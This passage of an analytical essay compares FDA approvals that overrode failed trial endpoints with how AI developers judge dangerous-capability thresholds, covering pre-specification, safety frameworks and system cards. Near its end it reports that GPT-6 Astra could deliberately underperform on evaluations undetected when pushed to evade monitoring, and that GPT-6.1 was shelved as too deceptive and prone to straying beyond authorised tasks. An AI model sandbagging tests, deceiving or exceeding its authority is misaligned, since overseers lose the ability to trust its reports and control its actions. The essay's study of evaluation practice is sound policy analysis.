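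COPERNICUS, a trial of 2,289 patients with severe heart failure, confirmed the survival benefit. This time death from any cause was the primary endpoint. There were 190 deaths on placebo and 130 on carvedilol, a 35% reduction in the death rate (p = 0.0014 after adjustment for the interim analyses). The earlier surprise finding was right about the direction of the effect but may have exaggerated its size. If the true reduction in the earlier trials had also been 35%, a difference as large as the one reported would have occurred only about 11% of the time. The patients in COPERNICUS were sicker, so the true effect may also have differed between the trials.

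A few years later, the FDA again ruled in favor of carvedilol despite a missed threshold. The CAPRICORN trial tested the drug on 1,959 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a recent heart attack. The investigators originally chose death from any cause as the primary endpoint. During the trial, they switched to a composite of deaths and hospital stays, and set a stricter threshold for deaths alone. The composite failed, but deaths fell from 15% to 12%, with a p-value of 0.03. That would have passed under the original plan but missed the revised threshold, which Pink Sheet's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*, a trade report, gives as 0.004.

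The FDA's advisers nonetheless supported approval in January 2003, citing other trials of carvedilol and experience with other beta blockers. This case was easier than the first because the investigators had named the outcome from the start, and other researchers had gathered much of the supporting evidence from other patients. But doctors could not learn from the revised label that the drug had missed its threshold.

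### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with over 1,600 patients with early Alzheimer's. The primary endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory, judgment and daily functioning, on which higher scores are worse.

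In March 2019, Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The analysis pooled the two trials on the assumption that the drug would do about equally well in each. When the company analysed the full data some months later, it found that the results had diverged. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo (p = 0.01). In ENGAGE, they declined 0.03 points more (p = 0.83). Averaging the two differences gives a benefit of 0.18 points, with a p-value of roughly 0.1.

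Biogen attributed the difference to dosing. A change to the protocol had allowed some patients to receive more of the drug, and the change had a larger effect on EMERGE, which had started slightly later. The explanation was plausible, and Biogen could have tested it in a third trial. But the company came up with it after seeing which trial succeeded, and patients who manage to stay on a full dose may differ from those who do not.

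The FDA's clinical reviewers viewed the drug favourably, but the main statistical reviewer concluded that the trials did not provide substantial evidence. In November 2020, the agency asked its advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of everything else known about the drug. Of the eleven who voted, ten said no and one was uncertain.

In June 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval on a different basis, using the reduction in amyloid plaque as a surrogate endpoint. Agency officials had told the advisers the previous November that they were not using it that way, so the advisers never voted on the argument the FDA relied on. That argument was also weak, because the drug had also cleared a good deal of plaque in Biogen's ENGAGE trial, where patients did not benefit. About 35% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling on scans, compared with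 about 3% on placebo. Three advisers resigned over the decision.

In Europe, the EMA gave a negative opinion and Biogen withdrew its application, according to the independent French drug bulletin Prescrire. In the United States, Medicare, the government programme for older people, paid for the drug only in clinical trials, and few patients received it. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to complete a new trial to verify the benefit. Biogen gave up the drug and ended the trial in January 2024, saying it wanted to spend the money elsewhere.

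Nobody therefore knows whether aducanumab works. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes plaque, met its primary endpoint in 2022, with 0.45 points less decline on the same scale. This result makes it more plausible that clearing plaque can help, but it does not show that the FDA had good grounds for accepting plaque reduction as a surrogate in 2021, when earlier amyloid drugs had repeatedly failed.

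### Elevidys

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die young. Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, is a single infusion that delivers a gene for a shortened version of the protein.

Sarepta's first randomised trial of Elevidys had 41 boys aged four to seven. The primary measure of function was a 34-point scale of movements such as standing up, hopping and climbing a step. After 48 weeks, treated boys had gained 1.7 points and the placebo group 0.9, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Boys aged four and five did better on Elevidys than on placebo, but those aged six and seven did slightly worse.

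Sarepta sought accelerated approval based on the amount of shortened dystrophin in the boys' muscles. FDA reviewers objected that this measure had not been shown to predict benefit. The infusion contains the gene for the protein, so finding the protein in muscle shows that the gene is active there, but not that the protein protects the muscle. In May 2023, advisers voted 8 to 6 in favour of approval. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled the reviewers, and in June the agency approved Elevidys for boys aged four and five.

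A larger trial, EMBARK, was already under way and was supposed to settle the question. It enrolled 125 boys aged four to seven who could walk, and scored them on the same scale after a year. The treated boys gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group (p = 0.24). The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from about −0.4 to about 1.7 points, so the trial could not rule out either a small benefit or no benefit. On secondary endpoints, treated boys did better than the placebo group by 0.64 seconds at getting up from the floor and by 0.42 seconds over ten metres (both p < 0.005).

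Those p-values are too small to dismiss. But the movements on the scale overlap with the timed tests, so the secondary results were weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would have been, and the lack of a similar effect in the total score needed explaining. The FDA's review teams concluded that the trial did not provide substantial evidence. Marks overruled them again in June 2024, citing the timed tests and the protein data. The FDA extended approval to everyone aged four or over with the disease, including those who could no longer walk, whom EMBARK had not enrolled.

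In 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Older patients are heavier and receive a larger total dose, which may have raised their risk. Sarepta paused shipments in July at the FDA's request, and the agency later let them resume for patients who could walk. In November, the FDA limited approval to those patients and required its most prominent type of warning for liver injury. The EMA's expert committee had recommended against approval in July because the evidence of benefit was insufficient.

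The reviewers had mainly objected to the evidence of effectiveness. The deaths do not prove that objection right, but they show why it mattered. A small and uncertain benefit is little to weigh against a rare fatal harm, and the FDA had allowed the drug's use to spread to people in whom neither the benefit nor the harm was well known.

### AMX0035, which met its endpoint

By contrast, AMX0035, a combination of two existing compounds, succeeded in its first trial. Its developer, Amylyx, tested it on 137 people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses patients and usually kills them within a few years. The primary endpoint was the rate of decline on a 48-point scale of abilities such as speaking, walking and breathing. Over 24 weeks, patients on the drug lost 1.24 points a month, compared with 1.66 for those on placebo (p = 0.03).

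A p-value of 0.03 from one small trial is modest evidence, especially in ALS, where most drugs have failed. If only one candidate in ten works, a drug with a result this close to the threshold has at best about an even chance of working. Across all positive results from trials with 90% power, the average chance would be about 80%, because most of those results are stronger than this one. FDA statisticians also questioned how the analysis treated patients who had died. Amylyx's main additional evidence was that patients originally assigned to the drug lived several months longer in follow-up after the trial. But these were the same patients, so if the drug group had happened to include more people with slowly progressing disease, they would have both kept more of their abilities and lived longer.

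In March 2022, the FDA's advisers voted 6–4 that the evidence did not show the drug was effective. The agency took the unusual step of calling them back in September to consider further analyses from the company. By then, Amylyx was well into PHOENIX, a larger trial, and one of its chief executives promised at the meeting to take the drug off the market if PHOENIX failed. The advisers then voted 7–2 in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that month, citing the severity of the disease and the need for treatments.

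PHOENIX followed 664 patients for 48 weeks. It found no significant difference on the same scale (p = 0.67), and the survival advantage did not reappear. Amylyx announced the result in March 2024 and began withdrawing the drug in April. A similar reversal occurred in Europe with darvadstrocel, a cell therapy for fistulas near the anus. Its maker gave up the authorisation in late 2024 after a second trial (Prescrire, 2025). Even when a drug meets its primary endpoint, then, a decision that follows the endpoint can be wrong.

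### Troriluzole, a refusal

In November 2025, the FDA declined to approve troriluzole for spinocerebellar ataxia, a group of rare inherited diseases that gradually destroy coordination. The diseases had no approved treatment, and patients strongly supported the drug's developer, Biohaven. Biohaven's placebo-controlled trial of more than 200 participants had missed its primary endpoint, which was measured at 48 weeks on a scale of walking, standing and speech.

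Biohaven kept giving patients the drug and compared their progress over three years with records of untreated people from separate studies of the disease. It reported that the drug slowed decline by 50 to 70%. The comparison had its own protocol and met its own primary endpoint. According to Biohaven, the FDA refused to approve the drug because of possible bias, design flaws, a lack of pre-specification and unmeasured differences between the groups.

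The refusal fits the agency's general conditions for comparisons with people outside a trial. People who stay on an experimental drug for three years may be healthier, more motivated or better cared for than people in a disease registry, and scoring a rating scale takes more judgment than recording a death. Although a benefit could appear later, since 48 weeks is short for a disease that progresses slowly, the randomised trial gave little reason to expect an effect this large, and Biohaven planned the new comparison after it knew that the trial had failed.

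### What makes an override defensible

The table shows the main argument for each drug that went beyond a successful primary endpoint. Carvedilol's row concerns its first approval.

| Drug | Additional argument | Source of the data | Argument made before the results? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvedilol | Fewer deaths | Four US trials, with some support from a fifth abroad | No | A larger trial confirmed fewer deaths |
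| Aducanumab | Less amyloid plaque | The same two trials | No, officials adopted it after the advisory vote | The company cancelled the follow-up trial |
| Elevidys (2024) | Faster timed tests, more shortened dystrophin | Mainly the failed trial | The measures were planned, but not as a substitute | Two deaths led to narrower use |
| AMX0035 | Longer survival | The same patients, followed for longer | No | A larger trial found no benefit |
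| Troriluzole | Slower decline than in untreated people | Trial patients and outside records | No, planned after the trial failed | The FDA had refused it |

These cases are better suited to showing how particular arguments can fail. They cannot show how often overrides turn out well, because they are famous for their dramatic outcomes. Measuring that rate would require following all 21 drugs in Johnston's sample and all 22 in Siebert's through later trials, and many of those drugs will never have one. Mistaken refusals are even harder to count, because a company that cannot sell a drug has little reason to pay for the trial that would prove the regulator wrong.

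All five diseases were severe, so severity alone does not distinguish the good arguments from the bad. Severity can justify accepting more uncertainty, but it does not make a result more likely to be true. The type of outcome matters more. Fewer deaths would be a benefit under almost any view of the disease, whereas less plaque or more shortened dystrophin helps patients only if a further biological claim is correct. But an unexpected fall in deaths can be false, as it was with vesnarinone, so another trial should follow unless the supporting evidence is already strong.

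Supporting data are most useful when a problem that might have distorted the main trial's result could not have affected them. The other beta-blocker trials behind the CAPRICORN decision had different patients, investigators and sponsors, so a chance imbalance in CAPRICORN could not have produced their results. AMX0035's survival data offered little of this protection. For each piece of evidence, reviewers can ask whether it would still look favourable if the main trial's result were due to chance.

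Sponsors can also plan for a valuable secondary result without giving up the limit on false positives. SmithKline Beecham could have pooled deaths across the US trials in its original plan and split the 5% allowance, testing exercise at 0.049 and deaths at 0.001. This would have made the exercise test only negligibly stricter. Exercise would still have failed, but deaths, with a p-value of about 0.0006, would have passed if the plan had also covered early stopping. A badly chosen split can fail too, as in CAPRICORN, where the investigators gave deaths too little of the allowance. A reviewer who later overrides such a split at least knows exactly what the plan required and by how much the trial missed it.

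People who object to approving a drug are sometimes wrong, as most of the first carvedilol committee were. But the published reviews of aducanumab and Elevidys at least show which evidence the statisticians rejected and which arguments prevailed. Outside advice is less common than the famous cases suggest. The FDA convened an advisory committee for only 3 of the 21 drugs Johnston's team studied. Advice is also of limited use if officials then decide on grounds the advisers never considered.

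A follow-up trial can limit the damage from a wrong decision if it finishes and someone acts on the result. PHOENIX was already recruiting when the FDA approved AMX0035, and the company had said publicly what it would do if the trial failed. The drug was on the market for about a year and a half. Aducanumab's follow-up trial had a deadline nine years after approval, and after EMBARK missed its endpoint, the FDA widened the use of Elevidys instead of restricting it. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, which BioSpace's *6 Drugs Approved Despite Failed Trials or Minimal Data* described as a sign of a tougher approach.

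The FDA often orders companies to carry out studies after a drug is approved, but many of these studies are late. Siebert examined safety studies that the FDA required for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. Of the 470 due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 345 (73%), and only 157 (33%) on time. Confirmatory trials of effectiveness follow different rules, so their rates may be higher or lower. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that such a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. To make the trial binding in practice, the agency and the sponsor would also have to agree beforehand on the trial result that would end the approval.

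## How AI developers now decide whether a model is dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. They have been much less specific about which test results would show that a model has reached that level. A drug sponsor in the same position would have told the FDA what its drug is supposed to do, but not which measurement would count as success.

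### What the policies fix in advance

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches the second, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

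Footnotes define several of these terms. The team has millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes, "a small number" means something like hundreds, and the harm is at least comparable to that of COVID-19. "Otherwise" means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. This 2023 baseline works like a control group. If Anthropic compared each new model only with its predecessor, every step might look small while the total help available to an attacker kept growing. But Anthropic does not specify an experiment, so it leaves open how many teams would have to try, what they would have to achieve, and how much more often they would have to succeed with the model than without it.

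OpenAI assessed Astra against the High and Critical thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards of that standard even during development. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to use. The consequences of each classification are fairly clear, but how much risk reduction is sufficient remains largely open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that nobody can tell how much assurance about the safeguards against misuse would be enough.

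Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for some areas of risk. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its procedure as a holistic assessment that starts with early-warning evaluations, analyses the model's capabilities more broadly, and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. This resembles the FDA's totality-of-evidence review, except that the company both produces the evidence and judges it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

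### Anthropic's move away from named tests

Thresholds of this kind go back to early 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that designs evaluations of dangerous capabilities, worked out what to ask of AI developers. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, describes the result as a conditional promise. If a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have matching safeguards or stop advancing the model until the safeguards are ready. People who disagree about how fast AI is progressing can still agree on such a promise, because it requires nothing if the ability never appears. Painter also found that the promise made companies spend more on safety and security, since a lack of safeguards could one day delay their products.

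Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023 and has revised it many times. The table lists the changes that most affect how the company decides whether a model is dangerous.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Evaluations specified in advance, repeated every three months, with 1% of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold margin of scale below each threshold |
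| 2.0 | October 2024 | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold replaces the specified evaluations; general requirements replace the 1% and the sixfold margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops its commitment to define the next level's evaluations before it needs them |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Published risk reports and safety goals come in; the commitment to pause goes |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
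| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A further revision of the AI research threshold |

Anthropic had trouble keeping to the first version of its policy. After a year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in the policy's test of autonomy with others it considered better. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. Replacing the tasks resembles changing an endpoint in a drug trial. Anthropic declared the change, unlike most of the trialists whose reports the COMPare project checked, but only Anthropic judged whether the new test was stricter.

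It gave two reasons for dropping specified evaluations in version 2.0. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or trigger a warning well below the level that matters, and the most accurate tests change so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical. These are good reasons not to write a particular test into a policy meant to last for years, but weaker reasons not to fix the test for a particular model a few weeks before running it. A drug sponsor does not use the same endpoint for every drug, and it can amend a protocol if it does so before seeing the results.

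In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. At each threshold, it asks developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether its own assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

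Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, set out the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026. The first is that the risk depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. The second is that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. This put its evaluators under the opposite pressure to a drug sponsor, which profits from finding an effect.

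Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it will break. They remain concerned, among other things, that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

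The risk reports let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasoning, but a company that writes its argument after seeing the results can choose one that fits them. Readers cannot tell whether different results would have changed the verdict. Drug trials address this problem through pre-specification, which a longer explanation does not replace.

### Twice the expected rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most numerical in its policy. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, that AI's own research work plausibly caused much of the increase, and that progress seem likely to speed up further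 if the trend continues.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by nine in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

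The baseline is either the rate of progress Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI or the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer's capability index used to rise by at most 10 points a year. This year it would have risen by only 5 without AI's help, because the easy improvements have run out, but with that help it rises by 10. AI has doubled this year's rate, but 10 is not double the historical maximum, so the model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic settled this case in the July revision, reasoning that progress may simply continue at a steady pace if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

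Suppose the index rises by 17 points, which is short of 20. The threshold is still met if the developer expects a rise of 21 points next year. Another index that gives more weight to programming might already have risen by 22 points. "Aggregate capabilities" is an even vaguer description of what to measure than "mortality", the FDA's example of a poorly defined endpoint. Anthropic doesn't name the index or the period over which to measure it, and it has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

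Anthropic also changed its threshold while the evidence was coming in. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models this capable whether or not they reached the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a single, higher one based on the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it in July, saying that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

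Anthropic logged and explained the April and July revisions. But the FDA allows late changes to a trial's plan because the statisticians are still blinded, whereas the people revising Anthropic's threshold worked at the company and could watch its progress from month to month. Outsiders have no way to rule out that they moved the threshold to suit themselves, though this does not show that they did.

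In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A few days earlier, METR, which had seen internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. By that measure, a doubling had arguably already happened. But the measure covers only part of what the threshold covers, so Anthropic could reasonably have called the doubling observed, expected or unproven.

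The number still limits judgment in some ways. Anthropic cannot declare the threshold crossed just because its engineers have become twice as productive, and anyone who disputes its verdict knows which ratio to argue about. But because the test depends on what Anthropic "expects", it is hard to force a verdict the company does not want. No particular result would have forced Anthropic to declare the threshold met in November, since a more modest forecast would have been difficult to refute. This is less of a defect in a warning than it would be in a drug approval, because a forecast can bring safeguards forward before the danger arrives, whereas approving a drug because its sponsor expects a future trial to succeed would defeat the purpose of trials.

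Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to work such as security research, central logging of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but not to a pause. Anthropic declared early that the threshold had been met. This is only one case, but it fits the argument that a company will be more candid when the consequences are lighter.

### What system cards leave out

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for how developers describe their chemical and biological tests. Two of them cover how developers draw conclusions from results. For each test, a system card should give the scores that would indicate that the capability is present or absent, and state whether the developer chose them before running the test. For the overall conclusion, the card should state which results would have changed it, and whether the developer had shared that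 interpretation in advance with the public or a credible third party.

The standard includes an invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory skill on which science undergraduates average 60%. The test is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it. The 60% line can therefore serve as a rule-out criterion but not a rule-in criterion, and even the rule-out depends on good elicitation.

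*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this standard with the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully, when each criterion is scored on the card and test that met it best. For its best-reported test, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude card 11 of 23 and the Gemini card 5 of 19.

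No card met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been false. Grading required judgment, and all three auditors had helped write the standard, but they usually assessed each test independently before comparing notes, and they invited the companies to object. The three cards were among the most detailed of their time, so the average card was probably worse.

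Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. Developers could revise this set later and would not be bound to a fixed rule. This largely answers Anthropic's objection that tests change too quickly. A revised prediction would still be useful, because readers could see what had changed and when.

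OpenAI's more recent cards do somewhat better. The GPT-6 Astra card gives cutoffs for its main biology tests. It mentions further laboratory studies as evidence that might change the verdict, but doesn't specify what result would change it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the evaluations used to assess the High and Critical thresholds in biology from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests were supposed to count. If OpenAI settled that division before running the tests, it would come close to the distinction between primary and exploratory endpoints.

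OpenAI also keeps a dated change log for the Astra card. In September 2026 it recorded corrected scores for a health test that had been set up incorrectly, the removal of a chart, and a clarification of which alignment tests the company had built after training. A log like this helps with the problem that Holst and colleagues found in trial registries, where readers can detect a change only by checking old versions of an entry. But the log starts when the card is published, so it cannot show whether the company changed its interpretation between seeing the results and publishing them.

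### From "lacks the capability" to "cannot rule it out"

In early 2025, developers usually concluded that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Critics complained that the published results often looked strong and that developers did not explain how such results supported this conclusion. OpenAI judged that o3 was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats but could not yet do so. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and its score on the fourth left little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI did not state what result would have changed its conclusion.

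Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help reliably with the hardest stages of making a weapon. In the model card, it compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on one of the six, because the experts had taken a harder version. Success on written questions does not prove that a model can help in a laboratory. But scores like these cannot rule the capability out, so Google must have based its conclusion on something else, which it barely explained in the card.

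Small choices in scoring can also hide a difference between models. When OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer on a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers required every correct answer to be selected, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. On a separate test of AI research skill, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, with one attempt per task. It later allowed several attempts, and the score rose to about 0.72. Allowing several attempts may be closer to how people use a model, since they can often try again, but a developer that has seen both scores should not be free to choose between them.

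A developer can also reuse a test that it earlier called inadequate. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology tests had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. Anthropic used the same set again for the Claude 4 models and reported that the models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier criticism.

Painter traces the problem to a confusion between two kinds of testing. A developer can explore what a model does, or it can find the upper limit of the model's ability by giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second kind supports the conclusion that a model can't do something, and it is becoming difficult to find tasks that are hard enough. METR built research tasks meant to take a human expert eight hours, and by early 2025 models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter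 expected that developers would have to rely less on evidence that a model is incapable and more on safeguards.

During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started to treat their most capable models as possibly dangerous in biology and to argue that safeguards made them safe to release. Anthropic now sells the same model as both Fable and Mythos, so it can no longer decide who may use the model based on its capabilities alone.

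This approach suits the evidence better because developers no longer have to explain away high scores. It also gives them a sensible default when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI applied this default to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, so it tightened security more than three weeks before reaching a firm conclusion.

That later verdict also required judgment, despite the striking results. The Critical threshold requires unaided attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the main evidence that OpenAI described concerned a browser, a browser component and an operating system, and experts led some of the sessions. OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few systems to many, and it chose the more cautious conclusion. Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark shows that it was at least as capable as the hardest task required, but does not set an upper limit on its capability.

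Evidence on the other way of reaching the threshold, carrying out a novel attack when given a high-level goal, came later from outside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports results from a simulated corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the last one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, included as a control, failed every test, which shows that the tests were not simply easy.

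A developer that treats a capability as present must then show that its safeguards work, which also requires a success criterion. At Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for cyberattack requests, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, the test requests were designed to be difficult, and OpenAI has further layers of protection that this test left out. OpenAI also runs a separate test that Astra passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. But when the company announced the 91.5% rate, it did not give a rate below which it would have withheld the model.

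OpenAI has set such a rule elsewhere. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors watch its models during training and testing and page staff if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Developers still sometimes conclude that a model cannot do something, especially when they assess its behavior. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk of Astra evading monitors may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the card, calls the claim about hidden reasoning unjustified. The objection is reasonable because the same card reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring,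 could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A model that can do this could also produce a misleadingly low score on a dangerous capability evaluation. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note to its alignment results saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

A few weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI held back the model intended to succeed it. The company had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It had paused part of its training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer, restarting that run on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

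Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead.

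OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1, a planned product in a competitive market, because of its own tests. This is good evidence that developers will not always find a reason to release. However, the model failed because of its behavior rather than its capabilities, and a company may find it easier to stop a model that disobeys its users than one that could help people do harm. Outsiders also know little about the standard GPT-6.1 missed or how far it fell short, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a fixed threshold or made a judgment that could have gone the other way.

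A stopped release also raises the problem of multiplicity, because each new candidate tested is another chance for an unsafe model to pass by mistake. The commentary on Astra's card suggests that OpenAI could do most of GPT-6.1's training within a week. If so, a developer could quickly adjust a failed model and test it again. Suppose an alignment test wrongly passes one unsafe model in ten. If the results are independent, a developer that tests five unsafe candidates and releases the first to pass has about a 41% chance of releasing one of them. Real improvements between candidates would lower that risk, but training a model to do well on the test would raise it. Drug applications must include failed trials, and anyone judging GPT-6.2 would likewise need to know about its failed predecessor.

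## Differences between drugs and AI models that change the procedure

A drug sponsor hopes its trial will find an effect, whereas an AI developer testing for a dangerous capability usually hopes to find nothing. Many of the rules for drug trials exist to stop sponsors from finding effects that aren't there, so a developer that copied them unchanged would be guarding against finding capabilities that don't exist rather than missing ones that do. Unlike drugs, models can also gain abilities after a test, and some can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

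### The burden of proof

Statisticians begin a drug trial with the null hypothesis, the assumption that the drug does nothing. The sponsor has to produce data that would be surprising if that assumption were true. A trial too small to detect the drug's effect leaves the drug unapproved, so a sponsor that runs one mostly hurts itself.

Suppose a developer adopted the same null hypothesis for a biology evaluation. It would assume that its model gives novices no help, and would call the model dangerous only if an uplift trial reached the usual 0.025 significance level. If the model actually raises novices' average score on a laboratory task by half a standard deviation, a trial with 100 people in each group has about a 94% chance of detecting this, while a trial with 10 people in each group has about a 20% chance. The smaller trial is much cheaper, and about four times out of five it lets the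 developer report no significant uplift.

Sloppy grading, unmotivated participants and low-effort elicitation all help the developer in the same way. Even correcting for multiplicity, which protects patients from useless drugs, would work against the public here. If the developer tested ten dangerous skills in ten trials and applied a Bonferroni correction, the larger trial's chance of detecting this effect would fall from 94% to about 77%.

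Drug regulation already contains a remedy for this difference, so it can still serve as a model if the test is reversed. In a non-inferiority trial, a small sample counts against the sponsor, and US law requires the applicant to show that a drug is safe. A capability evaluation is a kind of safety test, so developers should presume that a model has the capability until they have good evidence that it does not. *What Does the FDA Do?*, from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, makes the broader case for putting the burden of proof on manufacturers. It argues that if they do not have to prove safety before a sale, the public or an enforcement agency has to find the harm afterwards, often too late to repair it.

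The reversed burden is much harder to meet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show what a model can do but can never establish an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

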